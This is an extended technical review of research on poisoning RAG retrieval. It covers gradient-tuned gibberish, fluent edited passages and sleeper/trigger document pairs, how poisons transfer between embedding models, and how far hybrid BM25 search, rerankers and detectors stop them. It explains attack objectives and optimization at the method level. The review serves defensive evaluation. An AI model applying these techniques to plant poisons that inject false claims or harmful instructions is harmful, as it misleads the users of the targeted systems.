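All three of these tests count a poison as a failure if it misses the second model's top 20, but fusion rules often use longer lists. Suppose a system merges the top 100 results from two embedding models with reciprocal rank fusion, and a poison ranks first with the model it targets and 60th with the other. The tests would count this poison as a failure, yet its merged score would be 1/61 + 1/120, or 0.0247. A genuine passage with the same rank in both lists would outscore it only if that rank were 20th or better. If the poison were absent from the second list, a rank of 61st in both would be enough.

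A poison can reach the top 100 far more often than the top 10. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten poisons on a topic to MS MARCO and attacked each model directly, a poison reached the top 100 for close to 100% of the topic's queries on every model. The average for the top 10 was above 50% on only six of the nine models. In a transfer attack, a poison whose tuned string has no effect on a second model may well rank far below 100th there, but a hit rate at 20 can't show whether it does. A transfer test meant to guide the choice of a fusion rule should record the poison's rank down to the full depth of the merged lists.

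### Stronger attacks and narrower targets

HotFlip is a weak attack by current standards, so models that resisted it may not resist a better one. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, the HotFlip method of Zhong and colleagues put a poison in the top 10 for 35% of known queries on E5 and 27% on GTR-T5, while GASLITE reached 100% on both. Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked three models outside their main set, including a small Qwen3 embedding model and GTE-ModernBERT, and again reached 100% for known queries. When the attack targeted a topic instead, the Qwen3 model and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average model in the main set.

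The 2026 test used larger Qwen3 and GTE models, and its broad sets of questions are much harder to target than a known query. Still, the attack's complete failure against GTE may reflect the limits of HotFlip as much as any strength of the model. Li and colleagues tried to find the source of GTE's robustness by changing a small Qwen3 model in two ways, but neither change consistently improved its robustness. GTE's developers have not published its training details.

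A stronger optimizer could worsen transfer by fitting the poison even more closely to one model's peculiarities, or improve it by finding more words that belong to the topic, which other rankers would also score highly. The part of *GASLITEing the Retrieval* on generalization doesn't show which effect is larger. It tests poisons on new question sets and attacks further models directly, but never tests a poison made for one model on another.

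A poison's target also affects how well it transfers. The HotFlip transfer tests used poisons for broad sets of questions, but an attacker with a message to spread is more likely to care about one topic. GASLITE's Harry Potter example includes the words "wizard" and "Radcliffe" in otherwise meaningless text. BM25 would count either word if it appeared in the query, and another embedding model would probably connect them with the films. Topic poisons may therefore transfer better than broad ones, so a rate below 1% for broad poisons may not apply to them.

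### Poisons made of influential words

*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that word choice affects transfer. Its attack, DIGA, doesn't use gradients. It starts from random combinations of words, favoring words that are rare in the collection, and repeatedly recombines the passages whose vectors are closest to the average of a group of queries. This design is based on the observation that, in dense retrievers, shuffling a sentence's words hardly changes its similarity to a query, but removing an informative word changes it a lot.

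Wang and colleagues tuned 50 passages to the embedding model GTR-base on NFCorpus, a medical collection, then ranked the same passages with two other embedding models and BM25. They compared DIGA with HotFlip and Vec2Text, a trained model that turns a vector back into readable text. Vec2Text takes the average vector of a group of queries and writes a passage whose vector should be close to it.

| Attack | GTR-base, the model attacked | ANCE | DPR | BM25 |
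|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vec2Text | 38.7% | 9.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| DIGA | 44.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

These are hit rates at 20. HotFlip was by far the most successful attack on GTR-base, the model it targeted, and the only one that never succeeded on another model. Wang and colleagues had shortened it from 5,000 steps to 500, but that can't explain the zero hit rates on other models, since the poisons still worked well on GTR-base.

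DIGA's hit rate on sparse retrievers, meaning keyword rankers such as BM25, is 2.9%, which the paper describes as "excellent" transfer. That is about nine of the 323 test queries and one fifteenth of DIGA's success on GTR-base. The test conditions also favor the attacker. NFCorpus has only 3,633 passages, so 50 poisons make up 1.4% of the collection, and its queries average 3.3 words, so one well-chosen word can match a large part of a query. The rate would probably be lower on a collection of millions of passages with longer questions.

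The experiment shows that BM25 can retrieve a poisoned passage even if its maker never optimized for BM25. Wang and colleagues attribute these hits to important query words in the poisons, an explanation that needs little further proof because BM25 ranks passages by matching words. Transfer to ANCE is harder to explain, and both attacks that achieved it almost completely failed on DPR. Disagreement between models would therefore have protected an ensemble of GTR-base and DPR much more than one of GTR-base and ANCE, but an operator could not have predicted this from anything in the paper.

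Vec2Text and DIGA have similar transfer rates, although Vec2Text writes fairly natural text and DIGA doesn't, so readability doesn't explain the differences between the attacks in this table. Their common feature seems to be content related to the queries.

Results on other collections also fit the idea that the Contriever poisons exploit the model, while DIGA's passages depend on matching the subject. Zhong and colleagues took 50 poisons tuned to Contriever with Natural Questions queries and added them to eight other collections, still searched by Contriever. The hit rate at 20 was 94.1% on financial questions and at least 69.6% on all eight, though the same poisons worked on no other model. DIGA's passages worked to some extent on other models, but never exceeded 1.8% when moved to another subject, even with GTR-base still ranking them. The comparison isn't clean, because the two attacks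 targeted different models and Contriever is unusually vulnerable to long vectors.

### Readable passages for a single question

An attacker who knows the question can also write a passage about it. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five passages for each of 200 questions, 100 from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions. Four support a wrong answer chosen in advance, each in a different style, and the fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. The system under attack retrieved five passages with Contriever and passed them to a language model.

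In the black-box version, the attacker knows the question but has no access to Contriever's rankings, scores or gradients, and tailors the passages to the question only through their wording. In the white-box version, the attacker also adds a HotFlip prefix tuned to Contriever to each passage. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the final response contained the wrong answer and not the correct one.

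Without any defense, the three language models Chen and colleagues tested gave the attacker's answer to 90%, 92% and 90% of the HotpotQA questions in the black-box version, and to 90%, 91% and 92% in the white-box version, where the passages were tuned to Contriever. A language model would rarely arrive at the attacker's chosen wrong answer by itself, so Contriever must have returned at least one of the poisoned passages for nearly all of these questions. Tuning to Contriever added almost nothing. Across all nine versions of the system, eight of which had some defense, white-box access raised the attacker's average success rate by one percentage point on HotpotQA and five on Natural Questions.

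Attackers may not even need to adapt the passage to the question. One of the older attacks in their comparison adds false passages without any text designed to help retrieval, and it succeeded on 88%, 90% and 85% of the HotpotQA questions. A false statement about the subject of a question is often relevant enough to be retrieved. By contrast, when Ben-Tov and Sharif planted their messages without optimized text, none reached the top 10 for any known query on any of their nine models. Those messages were toxic statements unrelated to the queries, so they needed the optimized text to be retrieved.

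The black-box passages in *Divide and Doubt* are not tuned to any embedding model, so their success on Contriever is not transfer in the strict sense. This is worse for an ensemble defense than transfer would be, because an ensemble relies on the poison being a bad match for every model except its target. A second embedding model that is good at finding text about the question is likely to rank these passages highly too.

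The tradeoff for the attacker is narrower reach. Five passages cover one question, so 100 questions take 500 passages, and the attacker has to know or guess each question. By contrast, 50 HotFlip poisons were enough to reach the top 20 for 95% of Natural Questions test queries on Contriever, including queries the attacker had never seen. Reaching that many queries with so few passages depends on a flaw in a specific model, which a second model probably doesn't have.

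### Why gibberish stays with its model

These results fit the argument that there is no reason to expect different embedding models to match meaningless strings to the same questions. A poison for a broad set of questions is almost certain to be a meaningless string, because no ordinary passage covers all their topics, while a poison for one question can be an ordinary passage on that question's topic. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by tuning broad and narrow poisons with the same method and comparing how often each works on other models.

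Of the more specific causes researchers have proposed, vector length has the best support. Zhong and colleagues capped vector length and showed that long vectors account for nearly all of the success of their Contriever poisons. In a related experiment in the reproduction, poisons tuned to Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, against 1.69 for ordinary passages in the same collection. For Dragon+, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65. An attack that makes vectors five times longer on one model may therefore barely lengthen them on another, even when both rank by dot product. Vector length explains why poisons tuned to Contriever work so well on Contriever itself, but not why poisons tuned to the other models also fail to transfer.

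In the 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues speculate, without testing it, that the attack transfers poorly because it depends too heavily on the gradient of the model it targets. HotFlip uses that model's internal vectors for individual tokens to choose each swap, and other models represent the same tokens differently. In the 2026 test, Li and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture, training and the geometry of the embedding space may cause poor transfer, but they did not test any of these causes either.

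They did study how geometry relates to direct attacks. On MS MARCO, models whose passage vectors all point in similar directions were more vulnerable to poisons tuned to them, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven models. That is a small sample, and the correlation covers white-box poisoning, not transfer. They then retrained a small Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out, which reduced the average cosine similarity between passages from 0.80 to 0.14 on one collection. The change did not make the model consistently more robust to reworded queries, and they report no test of the retrained model against poisons.

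Poisons may also fail to transfer because models use different tokenizers, which split text into the tokens a model reads. HotFlip picks tokens from one model's vocabulary, and a second model may split the resulting text quite differently. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that poisons can lose much of their effect even on the model they were tuned to, once the optimized tokens are converted to text and tokenized again, so token boundaries matter. Tokenizer differences can't be the whole explanation, though, because poisons transferred for fewer than 0.5% of queries between Contriever and its further trained version, which share a tokenizer, an architecture and most of their training.

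That pair is the closest thing in this literature to a controlled experiment, because the two models differ only in the extra training on search data. That training was apparently enough to stop the poisons from working. If this holds for other pairs, a further trained copy of the first model might be a sufficient second model for an operator who fears only gibberish tuned to a public model. Even a very different second model may be of little use against a readable false passage about the question, because the better both models are at finding relevant text, the more likely both are to retrieve it.

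## The Security Stack Exchange test of BM25 combined with vector search

The transfer tests ran each poison against a second retriever on its own. Testing hybrid retrieval directly requires planting poisons in a collection and searching it with the merged ranking. *Semantic Chameleon*, a March 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Thornton, does this and makes the strongest published case for hybrid retrieval. A gradient-based attack succeeded 19 times out of 50 against a dense retriever, but never when BM25 contributed to the score. However, when Thornton tuned the poisons for both rankers, they reached the top results every time.

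### Two poisons that must arrive together

The attack plants documents in pairs, a sleeper and a trigger. The sleeper is mostly ordinary text about a subject such as company login systems, with a few phrases meant to bring it close to the trigger in the embedding space. The trigger also opens with ordinary text, but its second half gives the harmful instructions. Thornton uses two documents because a single one would have to rank high for the target query and low for everything else, and it is hard to optimize for both.

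An attempt achieves co-retrieval if both documents reach the top k for the target query. Thornton also measures stealth, which requires the documents to appear for fewer than 30% of a set of benign queries. Each attack scenario listed in the paper has five benign queries, so the limit allows roughly one of them. An attempt succeeds overall only if it achieves both co-retrieval and stealth.

The collection holds 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a public forum on information security. The vectors come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The hybrid retriever uses the weighted sum of min-max normalized scores described earlier, with a weight of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 on the dense score.

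These poisons are mostly readable text on the subject of the query, unlike the gibberish in most of the transfer tests. They read this way because the optimizer, a version of GCG, could change at most 15% of a document's tokens, or about 30 to 50 out of 300 to 350, and because Thornton used GPT-2 to reject improbable wording.

OpenAI does not publish the weights of its embedding model, so Thornton also had to tune the documents on a proxy, and they probably lost some of their effect in transfer. A smaller test, on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor, suggests how much this could matter. It used the open model MiniLM-L6, so Thornton could tune the poisons to it directly, and all three attempts ranked first or second. The paper gives no hybrid results for that collection, so it doesn't show whether BM25 would stop these stronger poisons.

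### From 19 pairs to none

With dense search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attempts. With hybrid search, they did so in none of the 50 at any of the three weights. This drop is far too large to be luck if the 50 attempts were independent. Thornton tried three variants of the attack, and dense search retrieved both documents between 35% and 41% of the time for each.

Zero successes in 50 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The study calculates its uncertainty with Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. When there are no successes, the upper limit of a 95% Wilson interval is

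$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{1.96^2}{50+1.96^2}\approx 7.1\%$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, which might be enough for an attacker who can plant many pairs with little effort.

Even this limit assumes that the attempts were independent, and they may not have been. The paper doesn't report how many different target queries the 50 attacks used. In a pilot on the same collection, Thornton made three attempts at each of three queries and checked the top ten results. Both documents appeared there in none of the attempts on the login query, all three on the data theft query and one of three on the prompt injection query. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the query, so repeated attempts at one query provide less evidence than the same number of attempts at different queries. In the extreme case, if the 50 attacks shared five queries and all attacks on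 a query succeeded or failed together, the result would be equivalent to zero successes in five independent attempts, and the upper limit would be 43%.

The attacker may also not need both documents to be retrieved. In a separate test, Thornton placed both documents among five benign ones and gave them to five language models. GPT-5.3 produced the harmful instructions in the fewest scenarios (7 of 15) and Llama 4 in the most (14 of 15). With the sleeper alone, none of the models produced them. Thornton concludes that the trigger is necessary, but did not test the trigger alone. Since the trigger contains the instructions, it might well work without the sleeper.

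If it does, the important figure is how often the trigger reaches the top five under hybrid search. The paper doesn't report this, or how often hybrid search retrieved at least one document of the pair. Dense search retrieved at least one in 36 of 50 attempts, nearly twice as often as it retrieved both. A trigger that reached the language model without its sleeper would count in these results as a successful defense.

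The size of the benefit also depends on the measure. Only 3 of the 50 attempts against the dense retriever succeeded overall, meaning they achieved both co-retrieval and stealth. Hybrid search reduced that to zero, but the difference could easily be chance, so the case for the defense depends on the co-retrieval results.

### Why the pairs fell out of the top five

Thornton's explanation is that GCG raises similarity in the embedding space but cannot guide word choice for BM25, which ranks poisons lower if they lack the query's keywords. This is plausible, but GCG can guide word choice if the score it optimizes rewards keywords. The score in this attack did not. The later joint attack added a keyword term, and the same kind of search then found the words.

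It is also unclear whether the poisons lacked keywords. The paper doesn't report their BM25 scores, but the one example trigger it prints contains "bypass" and "enterprise", the main words of its target query apart from an abbreviation. A security forum has many genuine posts with such words, and some probably match the query better than a document that is half padding. BM25 may have excluded the poisons because genuine posts matched better, rather than because the poisons had no matching words.

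The design of the sleeper offers another explanation. Written out in terms of cosine similarity, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes for the sleeper $s$ is

$$\lambda\,(1-\cos(s,q_b))+\beta\,\cos(s,q_m)+\gamma\,\cos(s,t)$$

where $q_b$ is a benign query, $q_m$ is the malicious target query, $t$ is the trigger, and the three Greek letters are positive weights. The first term gets smaller as the sleeper moves toward the benign query. The other two get smaller as it moves away from the target query and from the trigger. As printed, the formula works against co-retrieval, which needs the sleeper to rank high for the target query, and against stealth, which needs it to rank low for benign ones. It also contradicts the paper's description of the sleeper as a bridge to the trigger.

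The formula may contain a misprint. If it doesn't, many sleepers were probably near the bottom of the top five even on dense search, so a slight change in the ranking would have removed them. That would fit the gap between the 36 attempts that retrieved at least one document and the 19 that retrieved both. It would also help explain why a BM25 weight of only 0.3 blocked every pair. At that weight, a poison that ranks first on dense search can outscore many genuine passages without any keyword match, but a sleeper that barely made the dense top five is less likely to.

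Reporting each document's rank in both the BM25 and vector search lists would resolve most of this uncertainty. The ranks would show whether BM25 pushed down poisoned passages that vector search had ranked highly or only those that were already weak. Only the first result would suggest that adding BM25 could help an operator facing a better attack.

### Adding keywords to the poisons

Thornton next tested an attacker who knows about BM25 and adds keywords to the documents. The test combined five keyword densities, from 1% to 15% of each document's tokens, with five fusion weights. The attacker did not achieve co-retrieval in any of the 25 settings.

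This is surprising, because BM25 should score such documents highly. In a document of 325 tokens, a density of 5% is about 16 tokens, enough to include each word of a five-word query three times. The sample configuration in *Corpus-Dependent RAG Poisoning* (Thornton, 2025), the study's code repository, sets BM25's $k_1$ to 1.5. With that value and a document of average length, three occurrences give a word 67% of its maximum contribution to the score. At a density of 15%, each word could appear about ten times and reach 87%. Few genuine forum posts would match every word of the query that well.

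Thornton's reasons are mainly about detection. A keyword density above 5% sets off an anomaly detector, and the documents get high BM25 scores on sensitive queries but low ones on benign queries, a pattern that a monitoring system can detect. Neither reason explains why the documents failed to reach the top five, since a high BM25 score on the target query should have helped them.

The choice of keywords may be part of the answer. The paper lists four ways of choosing them: words from the query, words with high TF-IDF scores (frequent in one document but rare in the collection), general attack vocabulary, and random words from the collection. BM25 scores a passage only on words that are in the query, so keywords chosen by the last three methods would raise the score only by coincidence. Five densities and five weights already account for all 25 settings, so Thornton cannot have tried every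 method in every combination. The paper doesn't report which settings used words from the query.

Adding keywords to an already tuned document could also have lowered its dense similarity, because the new words change its vector and the attacker doesn't tune it again. Joint optimization avoids this because each change has to work for both scores. The problem would therefore hinder a careless attacker much more than a careful one, but this is a guess, since the paper gives no dense scores for the documents with added keywords.

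A third possibility is that the sleeper document ranked too low. Co-retrieval requires both the sleeper and the trigger to rank high, and the description of the test doesn't specify whether both received keywords. If only the trigger did, the attack could have scored zero even if the trigger ranked first in every setting.

It is also unclear how many attacks Thornton ran per setting and which collection was searched. If there was one attack per setting, zero successes in 25 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%, even if the attacks were independent. These results are therefore weak evidence that an attacker can't make a passage rank well under BM25 by adding words, and the joint attack is strong evidence that some method works.

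### Tuning the poisons for both rankers

The joint attack optimizes a weighted sum of a document's dense similarity and its keyword overlap with the target query, and its search favors words from that query. Thornton gave the two parts the same weights as the hybrid retriever does, which assumes the attacker knows the defender's fusion weight. The test ran 25 trials at each weight, with five random seeds for each of five scenarios, on a sample of 2,000 of the 67,941 Security Stack Exchange documents.

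| Attack | Dense weight | Documents searched | Co-retrieval | Stealth | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.0 (no BM25) | 67,941 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 24 or 31 of 50 | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Gradient only | 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 | 67,941 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Joint | 0.7 | 2,000 | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Joint | 0.5 | 2,000 | 25 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 (36%) |
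| Joint | 0.3 | 2,000 | 25 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 (44%) |

The first row has two stealth figures because the paper reports 62% in its summary of the dense results but 48% in its comparison with hybrid search, apparently for the same 50 attacks.

Both documents reached the top results in all 25 trials at every weight. On average, the poisons ended with a keyword overlap of 1.00, the maximum, and a cosine similarity to the query of 0.81 to 0.84. In this test, at least, the two goals didn't conflict enough to stop a document from achieving both. The extra goal didn't require more rounds of optimization either, since Thornton allowed the joint attack 80 per document, compared with 100 for the gradient-only attack.

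Only the stealth requirement limited the joint attack. Its documents appeared in results for 39% to 54% of benign queries on average, above the 30% limit, so most trials didn't count as overall successes.

### Comparing 38% with 20 to 44%

Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval still "significantly raises the attack bar", comparing a 38% success rate on dense search with 20 to 44% for the joint attack on hybrid search. These rates measure different things, because the 38% is for co-retrieval alone, while the 20 to 44% is for overall success, which also requires stealth. On both measures, the attacker did better against hybrid search than against dense search, with co-retrieval rising from 38% to 100% and overall success from 6% to between 20% and 44%.

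The two tests differ in more than the retriever, so this result doesn't show that BM25 made the system easier to attack. The joint test searched a collection about 34 times smaller, which makes it much easier for a poison to reach the top. Suppose 100 genuine documents outrank both poisons in the full collection, leaving both far outside the top five. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about three of those 100 documents, so the two poisons would rank fourth and fifth. If the joint test also used the top five, which the paper doesn't state, the smaller collection alone could turn many failed attacks into successful ones.

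The smaller sample also makes stealth harder, because the poisons compete with fewer passages on benign queries. On the full collection, the joint attack would probably have a lower co-retrieval rate and better stealth, so its overall success rate could be higher or lower.

The two attacks also have different objectives. The paper's joint formula rewards a document for matching the target query, but it lacks a term that keeps the document away from benign queries and the terms that, as printed, push the sleeper away from the target query. The joint attack might therefore have beaten the gradient-only attack even on dense search alone.

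Thornton tested the gradient-only poisons on dense and hybrid search with the full collection, but tested the joint poisons only on hybrid search with the sample. Without a gradient-only baseline on the sample, we can't tell how much the keywords, the smaller collection and the new objective each contributed to the rise from zero to 100%. A fair comparison would run both sets of poisons against both retrievers on the same collection.

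Hybrid retrieval may still stop an attacker who has never considered BM25. But hybrid search is a common feature of search products, and the attacker in this study already knew the target query.

### Gradient-only poisons on Wikipedia

Hybrid search doesn't always stop even gradient-only poisons, as a test on a second collection shows. Thornton ran 25 gradient-only attacks on a sample of 2,000 articles from FEVER, a dataset for checking facts against Wikipedia, using dense search alone and the same three hybrid weights. Both documents reached the top five in all 25 attempts under every setting.

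Thornton explained the Security Stack Exchange result by saying that BM25 ranks poisons lower because they lack keywords. If that weakness lies in the poisons themselves, the explanation should apply here too. The results likely differ because few Wikipedia articles discuss bypassing a login system, so a readable document on that subject may be the best keyword match in the collection even if nobody tuned it for BM25. BM25 can keep a poison out only when enough genuine documents match the query better, so an operator can't rely on it for questions that the collection barely covers.

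The paper nevertheless reports an attack success rate of 0% on FEVER and describes the collection itself as the defense. The rate is 0% because every attempt failed on stealth, with the poisons retrieved for 92% to 100% of the benign queries, far above the 30% limit. But they were also retrieved for every target query, as the attacker wanted, and a language model that received them would have had the harmful instructions in its input. The stealth failure would not protect a user whose question retrieved them.

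Stealth matters if the operator monitors retrievals and removes documents that appear too often, but Thornton did not simulate such an operator. The paper's best detector, query pattern differential, targets nearly the opposite behavior. It flags documents when almost all of their retrievals come from sensitive queries. A poison that appears only for its target query passes the stealth test, but this detector is designed to catch it. Failing the stealth test is therefore a poor measure of whether a poison would be caught.

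The detector is of limited use on Security Stack Exchange, the collection where hybrid search did best. At a setting that raised about seven alerts a day, it found one in six poisons there, compared with two in three on FEVER at a similar alert rate. Thornton recommends the detector as a second layer behind hybrid retrieval, but at that setting it would miss most of the poisons that got through on a technical collection.

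The FEVER results also give a reason to suspect that the small sample affected the joint test. On 2,000 Wikipedia articles, poisons reached the top five under hybrid search without any tuning for keywords. The same might have happened on 2,000 security posts, although those posts would offer more competition. In the pilot with 96,561 FEVER articles, the poisons reached the top ten in all nine attempts but appeared for only 50% to 70% of benign queries. That rate rose above 90% on the smaller sample, as one would expect with fewer competing articles, though the pilot used different attacks. Thornton did not report hybrid results for the larger FEVER collection.

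### How much weight to give BM25

Thornton advises operators to set the dense weight to 0.5 or lower, which gives BM25 at least half of the total weight. The experiments don't support this choice over 0.7. Gradient-only poisons failed equally at all three weights, and the joint attack's overall success rate was lowest at 0.7, where it was 20%, compared with 36% and 44% at the recommended weights.

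The trend is uncertain because it is based on only 5, 9 and 11 successes out of 25. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 5 and 11 about 13% of the time. Still, the results are weak evidence against the advice.

Thornton attributes the rise to BM25 ranking keyword-heavy documents highly. That can't be the whole reason, because both documents already reached the top results in every trial at a dense weight of 0.7, so the entire increase at 0.3 comes from stealth. A more likely reason is that benign queries share few words with the poisons. Giving BM25 more weight pushes the poisons further down for those queries, while their perfect keyword overlap with the target query keeps them high there. Adding BM25 had the same effect on benign queries in the gradient-only results, where it raised stealth to 100%. For an operator who cares only about keeping poisons away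 from the target query, these results give no reason to prefer any of the three weights against the joint attack.

A heavy BM25 weight can also make ordinary search worse. Thornton did not measure this and lists it among the study's limitations. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis*, a 2026 study of question answering in particle physics, suggests that the effect may occur. Its search worked best with a dense weight of 0.9, and a little BM25 helped with technical terms and the names of detector parts.

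None of the hybrid results that Thornton reports in detail use a dense weight between 0.7 and 1.0, so they don't show whether a BM25 weight of 0.1 would keep out even gradient-only poisons. At that weight, a poison with the top dense score and no keyword match would score 0.90, and a genuine passage with a perfect BM25 score would need a normalized dense score above 0.89 to beat it. Operators whose search works best with a small BM25 weight may therefore get little protection from it.

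The paper's history helps explain its advice. Thornton's first version, published on the research archive Zenodo in December 2025, already recommended a dense weight of 0.5 or lower. Its summary reports the fall from 38% to zero and the 25 failed keyword settings, but no joint attack. According to Thornton's repository, the joint attack and the 25 FEVER attempts were added in March 2026 for a submission to AISec '26. The later Zenodo record attaches the March preprint but keeps the December summary, so someone who reads only the summary would find the recommendation without the experiment in which poisons reached the top results at every weight.

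## The SilentRetrieval test of fluent poisons against hybrid search

On the security forum, Thornton's gradient-only pairs disappeared from the top five as soon as BM25 counted toward the score. Hybrid search does much less against fluent poisons built from genuine passages. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) edited passages that a dense retriever already ranked first and added a false claim to each. Adding BM25 lowered the share of queries with a poison in the top ten from 84.6% to 79.2%.

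### Editing a passage that already ranks first

The attacker in this test knows the exact query, has the weights of Contriever, and wants the system to give a particular wrong answer. The attack begins with a copy of the passage that Contriever ranks first for the query, adjusted to roughly 100 tokens. A gradient-guided search then replaces a few tokens at a time, looking for the text $d$ that maximizes

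$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)-0.1\cdot\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{PPL}(d)-50\bigr)$$

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under GPT-2. The penalty is zero up to a perplexity of 50, and the search rejects edits that exceed this limit. About 95% of genuine passages fall within it. Finally, a language model writes a sentence that states the false answer in the style of the passage, and the attacker appends it. The finished poisons have an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages and 847 for gibberish made with the method of Zhong and colleagues.

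Qian made one poison for each of 3,452 test queries from Natural Questions and added them to a collection of 361,000 passages. With dense search alone, the poison reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries and the top five for 76.8%. In a similar test on the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages, the poison reached the top ten for 81.3% of queries.

A passage that already ranks first still needs optimizing because adding the false claim changes its vector. When Qian appended the claim to the unedited passage, the combined passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of queries, a surprisingly large loss for one added sentence. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Contriever apparently returned untuned false passages for nearly every HotpotQA question, although their attacker planted at least several per question and Qian's planted one.

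Qian reports the same 84.6% hit rate for the edited passage with no claim, with a claim from a fixed template, and with a claim written by the language model. Different endings should produce different vectors, so three separate measurements would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point. Qian explains that these versions share the same edited passage, so the hit rate may have been measured before the claim was added. If so, the finished poisons could rank lower than reported in both dense and hybrid search.

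### What BM25 and the reranker each removed

The defense tests added BM25, a reranker, or both. A reranker is a second model that rescores a shortlist of retrieved passages. The tests used a cross-encoder, which processes the query and a passage together. This is usually more accurate than comparing two vectors, but too slow for a whole collection. GPT-4 judged whether the system's final answer endorsed the false claim.

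| Retrieval on Natural Questions | Hit rate at 5 | Hit rate at 10 | Answers judged manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense only | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Hybrid | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Dense with reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid with reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

BM25 alone lowered the hit rate at 10 by 5.4 points, and the reranker alone lowered it by 11.4. Together they lowered it by 17.3 points, close to the sum of their separate effects, so neither makes the other redundant. But BM25 accounts for only about a third of the combined reduction, so 67.3% would be a misleading figure for the protection hybrid retrieval gives by itself.

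The effect of BM25 is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the dense hit rate is 83.2% to 86.0%, well above the 79.2% with BM25. But adding BM25 kept the poison out of the top ten for only about 186 of the 3,452 queries. The benefit was somewhat larger in the top five, which is what the language model received in the standard setup. BM25 lowered the hit rate there by 8.7 points, or 11%. In all four setups, the share of manipulated answers was 75% to 77% of the hit rate at 5. This suggests that BM25 and the reranker helped by keeping poisons out of the language model's input, and that the poisons that got in were about as likely to manipulate the answer as before.

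Qian does not give the fusion rule, the weight on each score, BM25's parameters or the number of passages the reranker received in the main text or the appendices. Other studies publish such settings. For example, *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a hybrid retriever that uses reciprocal rank fusion with weights of 0.4 for BM25 and 0.6 for the dense ranking. Its separate reranking setup gives 30 dense candidates to a MiniLM-L-6-v2 cross-encoder, apparently the same small model that Qian used.

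Without knowing the fusion weight, we can't tell why BM25 had such a small effect. BM25 may have had a large influence but still ranked the poisons highly because they matched the queries' words, or the dense score may have had most of the weight. An operator could expect more protection from a heavier BM25 weight only in the second case. The poisons' ranks in the BM25 list alone would show which explanation is right. The reranker must have received more than ten passages, because reordering a list of ten can't change which passages are in it.

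Using a larger reranker can lower the hit rate about as much as adding BM25 and keeping a small reranker. The hit rate at 10 was 68.9% for dense search with a 33-million-parameter reranker, compared with 67.3% for hybrid search with a 22-million-parameter reranker. The larger reranker added 180 milliseconds per query, compared with 120 for the smaller one. A 220-million-parameter reranker added 340 milliseconds and lowered the hit rate only slightly further, to 68.4%.

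Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found a much larger drop in success for other poisons. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o as the language model, an attack called Joint-GCG succeeded 94% of the time against a retriever alone but 32% of the time against a system that also split documents into chunks and reranked them. Joint-GCG tunes its poison to both the retriever and the language model, but not to a reranker. Some of the drop may also come from chunking, which can cut a poison in two. SilentRetrieval's poisons are already about the length of a passage, so they avoid that problem in Qian's test.

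### Transfer to five other retrievers

Qian also added the poisons tuned to Contriever, unchanged, to collections searched by five other systems. DPR and BGE-base represent each passage as one vector, while ColBERTv2 compares the vectors of individual tokens. The other two are commercial embedding models whose weights the attacker could not use.

| Retriever | Hit rate at 10 | Answers judged manipulated |
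|---|---|---|
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |

The hit rate averaged 64.7%, about three quarters of the rate on Contriever. By contrast, HotFlip gibberish transferred for fewer than 1% of queries between any two models that Li and colleagues tested.

These rates would make an ensemble far less useful, because a rule that requires two retrievers to agree would still admit many of these poisons. If the poison reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries on Contriever and 72.8% of the same queries on DPR, it must have reached both top tens for at least 57.4% of them, because the two percentages add up to 157.4%. Even for Contriever and Cohere's model, the minimum is 41.8%.

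The transfer rates may have little to do with the optimization. The poison starts as a genuine passage that Contriever ranks first for the query, and other good retrievers probably rank that passage highly too. Qian doesn't report how the other systems ranked the original passages, with or without a false claim added. The results therefore show that the poison works across models, but not that the edits help it do so.

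The poison may inherit its relevance from the passage it copies, which would explain both the transfer and the weak effect of BM25, though Qian did not test this. A passage that answers a question about a singer will usually contain the singer's name and some of the question's other words. The search that edits the text has no term that rewards keeping those words, but the fluency limit restricts how strange the result can become, so many of them may survive and still count toward the BM25 score. The subject may survive too, which would help the poison rank well with other embedding models.

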